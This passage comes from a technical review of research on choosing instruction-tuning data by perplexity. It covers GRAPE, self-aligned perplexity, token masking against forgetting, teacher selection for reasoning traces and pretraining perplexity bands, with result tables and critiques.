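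In the other experiment, the target model answered each question and GPT-4 corrected the mistakes with as few changes as possible. Mistral averaged 46.8% over the five datasets whether it was trained on these corrected answers or on GPT-4's own, although the corrected answers had a much lower average perplexity (2.47 against 3.81). Answers that mostly came from a weaker model were thus as useful to Mistral as GPT-4's. The further drop in perplexity brought Mistral no gain, but it brought Llama 2 a gain of 1.4 points.

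### GRAPE: keeping the most probable answer

For each question, GRAPE, a method from Zhang and colleagues, keeps the candidate answer to which the target model assigns the highest probability. The candidates come from existing datasets or from several models, and scoring each one takes a single forward pass.

The first test of GRAPE used UltraInteract, a set of about 80,800 coding, maths and logic problems with more than 280,000 step-by-step answers. Six models wrote additional answers, roughly ten times as many as the original set had, and a filter checked them. GRAPE kept as many answers per problem as the original dataset had. The comparison sets were the original answers, answers from the strongest teacher alone (the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1), and three times as many answers drawn at random. The figures are averages over nine coding and maths scores.

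| Training answers | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 | 20.3 | 45.1 |
| Strongest teacher | 32.7 | 38.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| Three times as many, at random | 32.7 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 39.4 |
| GRAPE | 36.3 | 41.5 | 24.1 | 56.7 |

GRAPE led the strongest teacher by 2.7 to 13.8 points, so the strongest teacher did not write the best training data for these models. GRAPE's 11.6-point lead over the original dataset on Qwen may be partly an error. After training on the original data, Qwen and the 3-billion-parameter Llama have identical scores on TheoremQA, a set of theorem-based problems, which looks like a copying mistake. Without TheoremQA, the lead falls to 7.4 points.

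The second experiment used already published data and included the lowest-probability and random baselines. The data came from Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, open model projects that reuse many of the same instructions for different stages of training. Zhang and colleagues found 350,400 instructions with at least two different answers, about 1.03 million instruction-answer pairs in all, and trained each model on one answer per instruction. The averages cover reasoning, knowledge, maths, coding and two versions of the AlpacaEval win rate.

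| Answers kept for each instruction | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability | 350,400 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 350,400 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Highest probability (GRAPE) | 350,400 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| All | 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

(The published results label the lowest-probability row "Highest", but it is the only row that fits the baseline the paper describes.)

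Random answers scored in the middle on all three models, which is good evidence that the probability of the answer matters. GRAPE beat them by 2.5 to 3.8 points with the same instructions and amount of data. Maths accuracy rose by about 4 points on each model and AlpacaEval scores also rose, but the gain on MMLU was only 1.4 points for Llama and Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen. On BBH, Qwen did no better than with random answers.

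Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that familiar answers move the model less from its pretrained state, has weaker support. They measured how far the weights moved in training. For Mistral, the distance was 8.006 after GRAPE and 8.029 after training on the lowest-probability answers, and the difference was under 0.5% for every model. A small change in weights can still alter the outputs a lot, so this result does not refute the explanation, but it provides little support for it.

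GRAPE's score is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues define it as the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every added token. Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal is in the Steps*, describe it as the average log-probability per token, which gives the same ranking as perplexity. If a 50-token answer has an average loss of 0.6 per token and a 200-token answer to the same question has an average loss of 0.3, their total log-probabilities are −30 and −60, so the first definition picks the short answer and the second picks the long one. Selecting by total probability would tend to teach brevity, while selecting by the per-token average tends to favour long answers whose later tokens are easy to predict.

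### Self-aligned perplexity

A model can assign low perplexity to an answer it would be unlikely to write itself. Ren and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be as repetitive as possible. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the repetitive answers had a perplexity of 4.55 under Mistral 7B, compared with 6.28 for GPT-4o's normal answers. Repetition makes text easy to predict, but Mistral is unlikely to answer so repetitively.

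They therefore propose a broader definition of familiarity. For a candidate answer $\hat y$ and a target model $M$,

$$F(\hat y) = \sum_{y} P_M(y)\; s(y,\hat y)$$

where the sum runs over every answer $y$ that the model could give, $P_M(y)$ is the probability of that answer, and $s$ measures how similar the two answers are in meaning. If $s$ is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, $F$ reduces to the probability of $\hat y$, which is what perplexity captures. Perplexity thus gives no credit for the many other phrasings of the same answer that the model might produce.

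Computing $F$ would take many samples per question, so the method approximates it. It chooses between whole strategies for generating answers, such as asking Claude for a direct answer or GPT-4o for a step-by-step one:

1. Take a small set of questions, usually 50, and have the target model answer each one.
2. Generate an answer to each question with every candidate strategy.
3. Put the target model's answer to a *different* question into the prompt as an example, with an instruction to follow its style. The different question prevents the model from copying the content.
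4. Compute the perplexity of each candidate answer after this prompt, average over the questions, and use the strategy with the lowest average to generate the full training set.

In three published cases, the two measures disagree about which strategy is best.

| Target model and task | Strategy | Accuracy after training | Plain perplexity | Self-aligned perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Step by step | 62.7% | 2.09 | 2.26 |
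| | Claude, direct | 59.2% | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| Llama 3, MATH | Step by step | 56.0% | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| | Claude, direct | 49.5% | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Qwen 2.5, API-Bank | Step by step | 41.0% | 3.02 | 2.98 |
| | Claude, direct | 46.1% | 3.14 | 2.90 |

In each example, plain perplexity is lower for the worse strategy and self-aligned perplexity is lower for the better one. (API-Bank tests whether a model can call software tools.) These are selected examples, and the average benefit is much smaller. Over 16 datasets and three target models, the strategies chosen using self-aligned perplexity averaged 64.19% accuracy, compared with 62.97% for the average strategy and about 63.5% for the best single strategy, Claude's direct answers. The lead over the average strategy grew to 3.5 points on tasks where accuracy rose a lot between 100 and 1,000 training examples, since the choice of strategy matters little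 when more training data of any kind hardly helps.

### Forgetting of other tasks

Familiar answers also seem to harm abilities outside the training task less. Ren and colleagues found that training Mistral on ECQA with human answers lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 41.3% to 25.8%, while training it on GPT-4's answers to the same questions raised it to 46.2%. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 13.2% with human answers and rose to 37.9% with GPT-4's. Human explanations of commonsense questions are short, so training on them may have taught the models to stop writing out their reasoning.

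Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, looked for the cause in individual tokens. They fine-tuned small chat models on MBPP or MATH with four kinds of training data:

- the original reference answers;
- "Self-Output", correct answers picked from 32 that the model itself generated for each question;
- "Rephrase", the reference answers as the model reworded them;
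- the reference answers with high-perplexity tokens masked, so that the model still reads these tokens but is not trained to predict them.

A single token's perplexity is the inverse of its probability, so the standard threshold of 2.5 masks every token the model gave a probability below 0.4, about 20% to 24% of the total. The table below averages the results for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B on both training sets. Changes are relative to the original model's accuracy, so a fall from 40% to 20% counts as −50%.

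| Training answers | Change on the trained task | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | −16.2% | −30.9% |
| Rephrase | −9.6% | −5.9% |
| Self-Output | +6.5% | −1.6% |
| Reference answers, surprising tokens masked | +4.4% | −0.7% |

Masking prevented nearly all of the forgetting and took only a few minutes of computing, whereas generating the Self-Output data took between 12 hours and more than two days. Masking worked best when the target model itself scored the tokens. Using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma to choose tokens for the 2-billion-parameter one gave worse results, probably because some tokens have low perplexity under the larger model but high perplexity under the smaller one.

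The comparison exaggerates the benefit of masking, though, because ordinary fine-tuning made the models worse at the task they were training on, which suggests that the training settings were too aggressive. With a learning rate 200 times smaller, ordinary training on MBPP lowered Llama's performance on other tasks by 1.6% instead of 34.7%, and raised its score on MBPP by 1.3%. Masking at this smaller learning rate gave gains of 1.4% on other tasks and 2.2% on MBPP. Masking a random quarter of the tokens also reduced Gemma's drop on other tasks from 38.2% to 8.6%, so training on fewer tokens accounted for much of the protection.

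Small differences in these results mean little, because one model trained with a KL penalty scored 2.2% higher on the trained task even though its total weight change rounded to zero. Masking only the 6% of tokens with a perplexity above 1,000 gave a stronger result, cutting Gemma's performance loss on other tasks to 2.9%. A few extremely surprising tokens evidently cause most of the harm, which fits the argument that the top of the perplexity range is mostly errors and oddities.

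Work on self-distillation in 2026 points in the same direction. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SDFT, in which the current model, given a demonstration of the task, acts as its own teacher and trains on text it generates. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation penalty, which does not change the training text, preserved 91% accuracy on held-out facts, compared with 78% to 84% for methods that constrain the weights.

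### Familiar but wrong

A model's most probable answer may be a mistake it tends to make, so most of these methods check the results first, but the check can be too weak. When Ren and colleagues trained Mistral only on its own answers that reached the right result, its accuracy on algebra was 25.7%, compared with 20.6% after training on human answers. On ECQA, which is multiple choice, its accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 68.0%. Many of the ECQA answers that passed the check had reached the right option by bad reasoning.

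How much correctness matters depends on the task. *Shape of Thought* (2025) compared correct human solutions with solutions by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that ended in a wrong answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 25% on GSM8K after training on the human solutions, 49% after training on the flawed ones, and 48% after training on correct solutions by the same Gemma model. On Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers are combined to reach a target, flawed solutions gave 18% and correct ones 34%. On MATH, flawed solutions did slightly worse than human ones.

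A GSM8K solution with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps, and it may show how to set out a word problem. In 2025 experiments by Ren and colleagues, removing GPT-4's incorrect maths answers or replacing them with rewritten correct ones changed the results by less than 2%. Their newer teacher models answered at least 90% of these problems correctly, so there were few errors to remove.

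### Long reasoning traces

GRAPE's rule becomes unreliable when the answers are long and come from several teachers. Just and colleagues tested it on reasoning traces of more than 12,000 tokens from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, using only traces with the right final answer. The rule worked among traces from a single teacher. They split each teacher's traces into thirds by average log-probability, and the third with the highest probability produced the best student for both teachers they tried. With QwQ-32B as the teacher, the student's average maths accuracy was 32.0% after training on the lowest third, 34.9% on the middle third and 38.2% on the highest.

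The ranking reversed across teachers. Qwen3-32B's traces had the highest average probability under both students but produced the least accurate models. When Just and colleagues pooled the teachers' traces and picked one per question, training on the most probable trace was barely better than training on a random one for a 7-billion-parameter student and worse for a 32-billion-parameter student.

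They blame the score for rewarding fluency over a very long context. Each token in a long trace has thousands of earlier tokens to help predict it, so a repetitive teacher can score well whether or not its individual steps are easy to learn. Their alternative, Local Average Log Probability, cuts the trace into steps $s_1,\dots,s_p$ and scores each step with only the question and the $k$ preceding steps as context:

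$$\text{LALP}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_i|}\ln P\!\left(s_i^t \mid s_i^{<t},\, s_{i-k},\dots,s_{i-1},\, x\right)$$

Every step counts equally, however many words it takes. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths tests.

| Rule for picking one trace per question | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.7% | 65.1% |
| Highest average log-probability (GRAPE's rule) | 41.2% | 63.2% |
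| Highest local average log-probability | 44.0% | 72.6% |

When they lengthened the context to half or more of the preceding steps, the ranking of the teachers gradually returned to the wrong order. This supports their explanation better than their other evidence, that steps in test solutions closely resemble some training step while whole solutions do not resemble any training solution. That evidence is weaker because short passages of algebra tend to look alike anyway.

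Research in 2026 extended the idea of choosing a teacher by how its text scores under the student. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) picks the teacher with the lowest average loss on the early tokens of its answers, so the candidates don't all have to generate full traces. This fits the finding about long contexts, since early tokens have the least preceding text to help predict them. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) samples 200 traces per teacher and computes a "Rank-Surprisal Ratio" from how high the student ranks each token and how surprising the token is. Students trained on traces from the chosen teachers were almost as good as those trained on traces from the best teachers. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) makes the choice during generation. The teacher writes several versions of the next chunk,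 the student computes the perplexity of each, and the method abandons unsuitable versions early.

A teacher whose text has lower perplexity under the student can produce better training data than a more capable teacher outside maths too. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), small models trained on summaries by Qwen3-14B did better than those trained on summaries by GPT-5-mini or legal experts. The Qwen3-14B summaries also had the lowest perplexity under the students. Their perplexity was 19.3 under the 0.6-billion-parameter student and 9.7 under the 8-billion-parameter one. However, the teacher and students belong to the same model family, so the result may not carry over to other pairs.

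### Larger models and longer training

The most serious objection is that a student learns little from a familiar answer. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) tested this by reversing GRAPE's rule. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B answered 12,000 maths problems, and for each problem the researchers kept either the answer to which the student assigned the highest probability or the one to which it assigned the lowest. They trained Qwen students of five sizes for five passes and tested them on ten benchmarks, nearly all of them maths. The averages below, in per cent, are calculated from their individual results.

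| Student | One pass, most probable answers | One pass, least probable answers | Five passes, most probable answers | Five passes, least probable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 21.8 | 13.3 | 23.4 | 15.6 |
| 3B | 29.7 | 18.7 | 32.1 | 25.5 |
| 4B | 44.1 | 35.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| 7B | 45.9 | 38.3 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 8B | 68.6 | 64.7 | 69.6 | 71.1 |

After one pass, the familiar answers were clearly better for every student. After five passes, the unfamiliar answers were better for the two largest students, winning on six of the ten benchmarks at 7B and nine at 8B. The familiar answers gave most of their benefit in the first pass, while the unfamiliar ones kept improving the models. Dang and colleagues conclude that small models can't absorb unfamiliar answers. Their 1.5-billion-parameter student, for example, repeated the question and then got stuck on a wrong result.

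GRAPE's main experiments trained for a single pass, so they would have missed such a reversal. But the final leads of 1.0 and 1.5 points are small, and each entry is the best of 20 saved versions of the model, which favours whichever run fluctuates more. One of the tests, AIME, has only 30 questions. The students also differ in more than size, since the 7-billion-parameter one is a specialised maths model. The answers come from two teachers, one of them from the students' own family, so the least probable answers may mostly be Gemma's. The experiment would then partly compare teachers.

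The same objection applies more strongly to masking surprising tokens. If a model gives the right year for a museum's opening a probability of 0.01, the threshold of 2.5 masks the token that carries the new fact. The models that Wu and colleagues trained could already write short programs and solve maths problems, so they needed less new content than a model learning an unfamiliar subject.

### Diversity and mixing answers from several sources

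Answers that are familiar to a model can also be too similar to one another. Zhang and colleagues tested the extreme case of their principle by training each base model on answers from a fine-tuned copy of itself. Compared with training on the original answers, the average score on the UltraInteract tests fell from 32.7 to 28.4 for Mistral, from 36.8 to 29.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 20.3 to 15.1 for Llama 3.2 3B. They attribute the drop to a loss of diversity. Wu and colleagues saw gains from self-generated answers, but they started from chat models that were already competent at the task and kept only correct answers, which may explain the difference.

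Schaffelder and Gatt studied diversity directly. They replaced the answers in the human-written Dolly dataset with answers from either one model (Llama 3.1) or four different models of similar size. After fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on each version, they computed the original model's perplexity on the new outputs.

| Answers used for fine-tuning | Perplexity of the outputs under the original model |
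|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.30 |
| One model | 1.26 |
| Four models | 1.38 |
| Human | 2.68 |

In Schaffelder and Gatt's experiments, training on one model's answers narrowed the range of what the fine-tuned model wrote, while training on answers from four models widened it slightly. The model trained on four also predicted held-out human text better than the model trained on one. Schaffelder and Gatt measured the spread of the outputs, safety, and bias in judging, but did not test whether the wider range makes the model more accurate.

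Ren and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from several strategies for three tasks and three target models. With 1,000 examples in total, a mixture of the three best strategies was about as accurate on average as the single best strategy (67.1% versus 67.3%). Using all three strategies in full, 3,000 examples, raised average accuracy to 69.8%, but adding the three weaker strategies, for 6,000 examples, lowered it to 68.9%. Results varied widely on the tool-use task API-Bank, where all six strategies together beat the single best by 12 points for Qwen and trailed it by 6 for Llama 3.

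### Hard questions with familiar answers

None of these results requires easy questions. An invented pool of two questions with two correct answers each shows why.

| Question | Wording of the answer | Conditional loss |
|---|---|---|
| What is 15% of 80? | Familiar | 0.2 |
| What is 15% of 80? | Unfamiliar | 0.5 |
| A competition geometry problem | Familiar | 0.9 |
| A competition geometry problem | Unfamiliar | 1.4 |

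Keeping the two highest losses in the pool selects the geometry problem twice, and keeping the two lowest selects the percentage question twice. GRAPE keeps one answer to each question, the ones with losses of 0.2 and 0.9. A researcher who wants hard questions and familiar answers would keep only the question-answer pair with a loss of 0.9, which is neither the highest nor the lowest in the pool. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier perplexity methods choose *instructions* by difficulty, whereas GRAPE leaves the instructions unchanged.

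However, the experiments on answers expose a weakness in ranking whole pairs. A pair can have a high conditional loss because the question is hard or because the answer is oddly worded, and the paraphrase results suggest that odd wording makes an example worse. Where several correct answers exist, scoring each question by its most probable correct answer would remove some of this effect. Question selection would then depend more on difficulty, and the training set would keep the better answer. None of the experiments above combined selecting questions with selecting answers, so the size of any gain is unknown.

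The studies directly conflict only on whether unfamiliar answers can themselves be better training data. Dang and colleagues' results for their two largest student models suggest that they can, after several passes over the data. In most of the other comparisons, which used models of at most 13 billion parameters, familiar answers worked better.

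## Correlations across many datasets and fine-tuned models

Some researchers score whole datasets by their average perplexity under a base model. They then fine-tune the model on each dataset and check whether those with lower perplexity gave better results. These studies cover far more models and tests than the fixed-question experiments, but they can't hold the questions, answer format or data source constant.

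### More than a thousand fine-tuned models

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, started 1,070 training runs and completed 1,059. They used 12 base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four each for English, Chinese and Japanese. The ten datasets, all in English, fell into four groups:

- general requests: Alpaca, LIMA and UltraChat (dialogues generated by ChatGPT);
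- code: CodeAlpaca and Magicoder;
- maths: OpenMathInstruct and MathInstruct;
- three parts of FLAN, which recasts older question-answering test sets as instructions.

Most runs made ten passes over 1,000 randomly drawn examples. The 12 benchmarks covered maths, coding, knowledge, exams and open-ended requests. Two models had evaluation problems, so the main results cover the other ten.

In many tasks and models, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model produced larger gains. Harada and colleagues call this a "Perplexity Is Key" law, but they show it in plots and give no correlation coefficient in the text. They measured topical similarity with BERTScore, which compares the vectors that a language model assigns to the words of two texts. The correlation between this similarity and the gains was 0.112, which is not statistically significant and would explain about 1% of the variation.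 They describe the correlation with average text length as modest. They don't specify whether their perplexity covers the response alone or the instruction as well, which can change a ranking completely.

The thousand models were all trained on the same ten datasets. These datasets also had similar effects across base models, and five underlying patterns accounted for over 90% of the variation in the gains. The sample size for judging which datasets work best is therefore closer to ten than to a thousand.

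Topic clearly mattered on some tests, despite the weak overall correlation. An earlier Japanese report by the same group, *大規模言語モデルにおける Supervised Fine-tuningの包括的検証* (2025), lists the results for each dataset with OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter English model. The table shows some of these results, as changes in percentage points, alongside the average number of words per example from the later paper.

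| Training dataset | Words per example | MATH | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 397 | +0.52 | −0.61 | +2.52 |
| LIMA | 392 | +0.32 | +0.61 | +0.29 |
| Magicoder | 300 | +0.34 | +4.27 | +0.41 |
| FLAN Comprehension | 262 | +0.08 | −1.83 | −0.62 |
| OpenMathInstruct | 140 | +1.34 | −1.83 | −0.46 |
| MathInstruct | 125 | +2.22 | −1.83 | −0.08 |
| Alpaca | 122 | +0.62 | +2.44 | +1.16 |
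| CodeAlpaca | 44 | +0.46 | +1.83 | +0.66 |
| FLAN Reasoning | 42 | +0.16 | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| FLAN Knowledge | 22 | 0.00 | −1.83 | −0.83 |

The two maths datasets helped most on MATH, and Magicoder helped most on HumanEval. Averaging over all the tests conceals such matches, because a maths dataset that helps on two maths benchmarks may do nothing for the other ten. Someone who wants a model for one task should therefore not conclude that topic is unimportant. (OLMo was also very weak before fine-tuning. It solved 3 of the 164 HumanEval problems, so a change of −1.83 means that it now solved none.)

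LIMA, a small, hand-curated dataset, did worse than Alpaca and UltraChat across the ten models. This fits the perplexity explanation, since human answers usually have higher perplexity than model-written ones. But LIMA differs from Alpaca in many other ways, including length and the kinds of request.

Harada and colleagues suggest that familiar data works better because the model has less to learn or unlearn. As evidence, they used OLMo's internal vectors for the training examples to count how many of each example's 300 nearest neighbours came from the same dataset. Fine-tuning on one dataset often made the others harder to tell apart, and they infer that it is safer to train on data close to what the model already knows. However, Magicoder was one of the datasets that had this effect, and fine-tuning on it improved scores on a wide range of tests.

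### InstructMining

In *Instruction Mining*, Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested how well perplexity and other quality measures predict fine-tuning results. They built 129 training sets of 1,000 examples each by mixing Alpaca, Open Assistant, and answers from Stack Exchange and wikiHow in random proportions. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each set and measured its loss on GPT-4's answers to 80 new instructions, treating a lower loss as the sign of a better training set.

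They then computed nine indicators for each set, including perplexity, answer length, vocabulary diversity, a score from a model trained on human preferences, and automatic ratings of naturalness, coherence and understandability. Finally, they fitted a linear regression of the logarithm of the loss on these indicators. The version they chose was

$$\ln L \approx 0.0274 - 0.0078\,\text{Rew} + 0.4421\,\text{Und} - 0.3212\,\text{Nat} - 0.1520\,\text{Coh}$$

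where Rew is the preference score and the other three are the ratings. It explained 52% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.522$) and did not include perplexity.

Cao and colleagues do report, however, that higher perplexity on its own went with higher loss, as did longer answers. Across the first 28 sets in their published results, the correlation with loss is 0.76 for perplexity and 0.63 for answer length. The correlation between perplexity and answer length is 0.95, so it is very hard to separate their effects in this experiment.

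The design makes this almost unavoidable. If $w_k$ is the share of a set that comes from source $k$, and $m_k$ is that source's average value for some indicator, the average for the whole set is roughly

$$w_1m_1 + w_2m_2 + w_3m_3 + w_4m_4$$

The four shares add up to 1, so only three of them can vary freely. Any indicator that averages a score over examples is then mostly a restatement of the same three numbers, apart from random sampling differences. With nine such indicators, a regression has little basis for choosing between them. Leaving perplexity out therefore does not show that it is irrelevant, and including it would not have shown that it matters. The fitted rule also penalises understandable text, which suggests that some indicators stand in for the source of the data. (Cao and colleagues put it down to translation tasks in the training data.)

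The losses for those 28 sets also varied little, from 0.960 to 1.048. When Cao and colleagues used the rule to choose 1,000 of 100,000 new examples, the loss was 0.958, compared with 1.001 for 1,000 random examples. On the Open LLM Leaderboard tests, a model trained on 10,000 selected examples averaged 58.65, and one trained on 10,000 random examples averaged 58.74.

### Influence scores in code pretraining

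A 2026 study measured the effect of single examples directly and found no consistent relation with perplexity. It concerns pretraining on program code, not instruction tuning. Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection for Code Large Language Models*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of code. They then took 20,000 unseen code samples, 2,000 in each of ten programming languages, and gave each sample an influence score:

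$$I(x) = L(D \mid M) - L(D \mid M_x)$$

Here $L(D \mid M)$ is the model's loss on a set $D$ of problems from a coding benchmark, and $M_x$ is the same model after one training step on the sample $x$. A positive score means the step made the model better at predicting correct solutions. To test the score, Xing and colleagues continued pretraining on either the 10,000 samples with the highest scores or the 10,000 with the lowest. The high-scoring samples gave better results on most benchmarks.

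The samples were grouped by perplexity, and the influence scores were averaged within each group. On the Java version of HumanEval, samples with low or high perplexity were more useful than those in the middle. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, average influence rose with perplexity and then slowly fell. On MBPP, it rose steadily. Depending on the benchmark, these results could support selecting high-perplexity examples, mid-range examples or everything except the mid-range.

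The differences were also tiny. Most group averages lay between −0.0004 and 0, while the scores of individual samples in a single programming language typically had a standard deviation of 0.0004 to 0.0024. A sample's perplexity would therefore be of very little help in judging whether it was worth training on.

One reason may be that a sample's usefulness depends on the task and changes during training, so a single perplexity ranking can't match it in every case. The influence scores for DS-1000 were negatively correlated with those for all three HumanEval versions (−0.11 to −0.38), so a sample that helped with one tended to hurt the other. The correlation between the scores at 20 billion and 100 billion training tokens was only 0.26.

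These results may not carry over to instruction tuning. The pretraining samples were code files without instructions, and the model was still learning to program. A single training step also can't show what a model gains from many related examples together. Still, unlike comparisons between whole datasets, the study compares individual examples, which is what a selection method has to do.

### Length, format and source

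Datasets that differ in perplexity always differ in other ways too. FLAN is the clearest example. FLAN Knowledge consists of trivia and yes-or-no questions, and its examples average 22 words, compared with 397 for UltraChat. A model trained on it learns to give very short answers, which prepares it poorly for writing code or explaining something to a user, so its poor results would be unsurprising whatever the data's perplexity.

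Average length does not capture this difference well. FLAN Comprehension averages 262 words, but its answers to questions about a passage are often just a few words, so the count evidently includes the passage. The modest correlation between length and performance in Harada and colleagues' study may therefore understate how much answer length matters.

Format can also affect the measured gain. OLMo scored 62.0% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, when the prompt contained no solved example, and 0% when it contained one. After training on Alpaca, it scored 59.7% and 61.4%. Depending on the prompt, the same training lowered its score by about 2 points or raised it by 61. After training on FLAN Knowledge, OLMo scored 8.3% on MMLU without solved examples, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The model had probably not lost that much knowledge, and may have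 stopped answering in the form that the scoring software expects. The group's earlier report also concludes that the type of question and its format matter, not only the subject.

Longer answers often have lower perplexity because their extra words are predictable, but the source of the data can reverse this relation. InstructMining's training sets with longer answers tended to have higher perplexity, probably because they contained more human writing from the web and less of Alpaca's short, model-written text.

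### A pattern between datasets can reverse within them

Even if perplexity correlated perfectly with benchmark gain across datasets, that would not show which examples to keep from one of them. Suppose a researcher sorts the examples in each of three datasets by perplexity, splits each dataset into thirds, and trains a separate model on each third. The table gives invented perplexities, with invented benchmark gains in brackets.

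| Dataset | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed chat answers | 2 (+7) | 3 (+8) | 4 (+9) | 3 (+8) |
| Short explanations | 5 (+4) | 6 (+5) | 7 (+6) | 6 (+5) |
| One-line trivia answers | 8 (+1) | 9 (+2) | 10 (+3) | 9 (+2) |

The dataset averages have a perfect negative correlation, with gain falling by one point for each extra point of perplexity, and the chat dataset is clearly the best choice. Within every dataset, gain instead rises by one point for each extra point of perplexity. Across all nine thirds together, the correlation is −0.8, which would look like strong support for choosing easy examples.

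A researcher who used low perplexity to choose the dataset would choose correctly. But if they then kept only the easiest third of it, the gain would be 7 points, compared with 9 for the hardest third and about 8 for a random third. The pattern can reverse because, in this example, the gap between datasets comes from the format of the answers, while the gap within each dataset comes from the difficulty of the questions. Statisticians call the mistake of assuming that a pattern between groups also holds among the members of a group the ecological fallacy.

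In real datasets, the relation might be the same at both levels instead of reversing like this. Comparing low-, middle- and high-perplexity bands within one dataset can test that directly.

Harada and colleagues' data would also allow a better comparison between datasets, because a dataset's perplexity differs between base models while its length, format and source stay the same. If familiarity itself matters, a dataset should help most in the models where its perplexity is lowest relative to the other nine datasets. Ranking the datasets within each model would avoid the problem that raw perplexities aren't comparable between models. Harada and colleagues released their fine-tuned models and benchmark results, so anyone could run this test without training a new model.

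## Direct comparisons of low, middle and high perplexity

Researchers can sort a single dataset by perplexity, split it into bands, and train a separate model on each. The bands then share a source, unlike the data in comparisons between datasets. The rules people now use to choose a band for instruction tuning come largely from two pretraining studies.

### Pretraining experiments

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, started with 7.6 billion tokens of filtered text from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. They scored every passage with a separate model and kept the lowest, middle or highest 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on each selection, at least nine per variant, and measured perplexity on 266 million tokens of held-out web text.

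Training on middle-perplexity data worked best, and training on the lowest-perplexity data worked worst. With a 52-billion-parameter scoring model, training on the middle half of the data lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Random subsets did worse than the middle band at every size. Selection improved with larger scoring models and with a scoring model trained on Wikipedia instead of CommonCrawl.

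The advantage was less clear after fine-tuning. On six classification tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, no single method or budget was best on every task. With each method at its best budget for each task, random subsets beat the middle band on two of the six.

*Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on two different collections. The Pile has 22 domains, including scientific papers and program code, and only 16% of it is general web text, while 81% of Dolma is web text from CommonCrawl. A 125-million-parameter model scored the text, and 1-billion-parameter models trained on the selected half. The table gives average accuracy on 33 question-answering tasks, rescaled so that 0 means random guessing.

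| Half of the data kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle perplexity | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |
| No selection | 13.73 | 13.84 |

The highest band performed best on the Pile, and the middle band performed best on Dolma. Choosing the middle band on the Pile would have been slightly worse than not selecting at all. All the models trained for the same number of tokens without repeating data, so the "no selection" row works as a random baseline.

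Part of the effect came from a change in the mix of text. Keeping the highest-perplexity band of the Pile nearly doubled the share of its two main web sources and cut the shares of arXiv, GitHub and PubMed Central to a third or less of what they had been. For a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 18.63 to 20.67, but the score for symbolic problem solving fell from 4.88 to 2.91.

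Ankner and colleagues also found that test-set perplexity, the main measure in the CommonCrawl experiments, can be a misleading measure of model quality. The model trained on the Pile's highest-perplexity band had a worse test perplexity than the baseline (8.51 against 7.83) but answered more questions correctly. Even so, a middle-perplexity filter remains a standard baseline in pretraining research, for example in *AutoData* (2026).

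Instruction tuning differs from pretraining in several ways that could change which perplexity range works best. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the model has no earlier abilities to lose, and one of the main arguments for easy examples doesn't apply. Half of a web archive is still very varied, whereas a tenth of a 10,000-example dataset is only 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning also usually makes several passes over the same data, and Ankner and colleagues found that selection stopped helping once the token budget required more than about two passes over the unselected data.

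### Counting the cost of scoring

Yin and Rush applied high- and middle-perplexity selection to fine-tuning, calling the methods Top-PPL and Mid-PPL, and counted the compute each selection method used. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2.5% to 100% of a pool of four instruction datasets. They compared Top-PPL and Mid-PPL with BM25, a keyword-matching formula from search engines; a small embedding model that finds examples similar in meaning to the target task; and LESS, which compares gradients.

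The table shows the compute needed to score the whole pool as a share of one full training pass, calculated from operation counts. All perplexity and gradient scoring used a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Training a 7B model | Training a 13B model | Training a 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Embedding model | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
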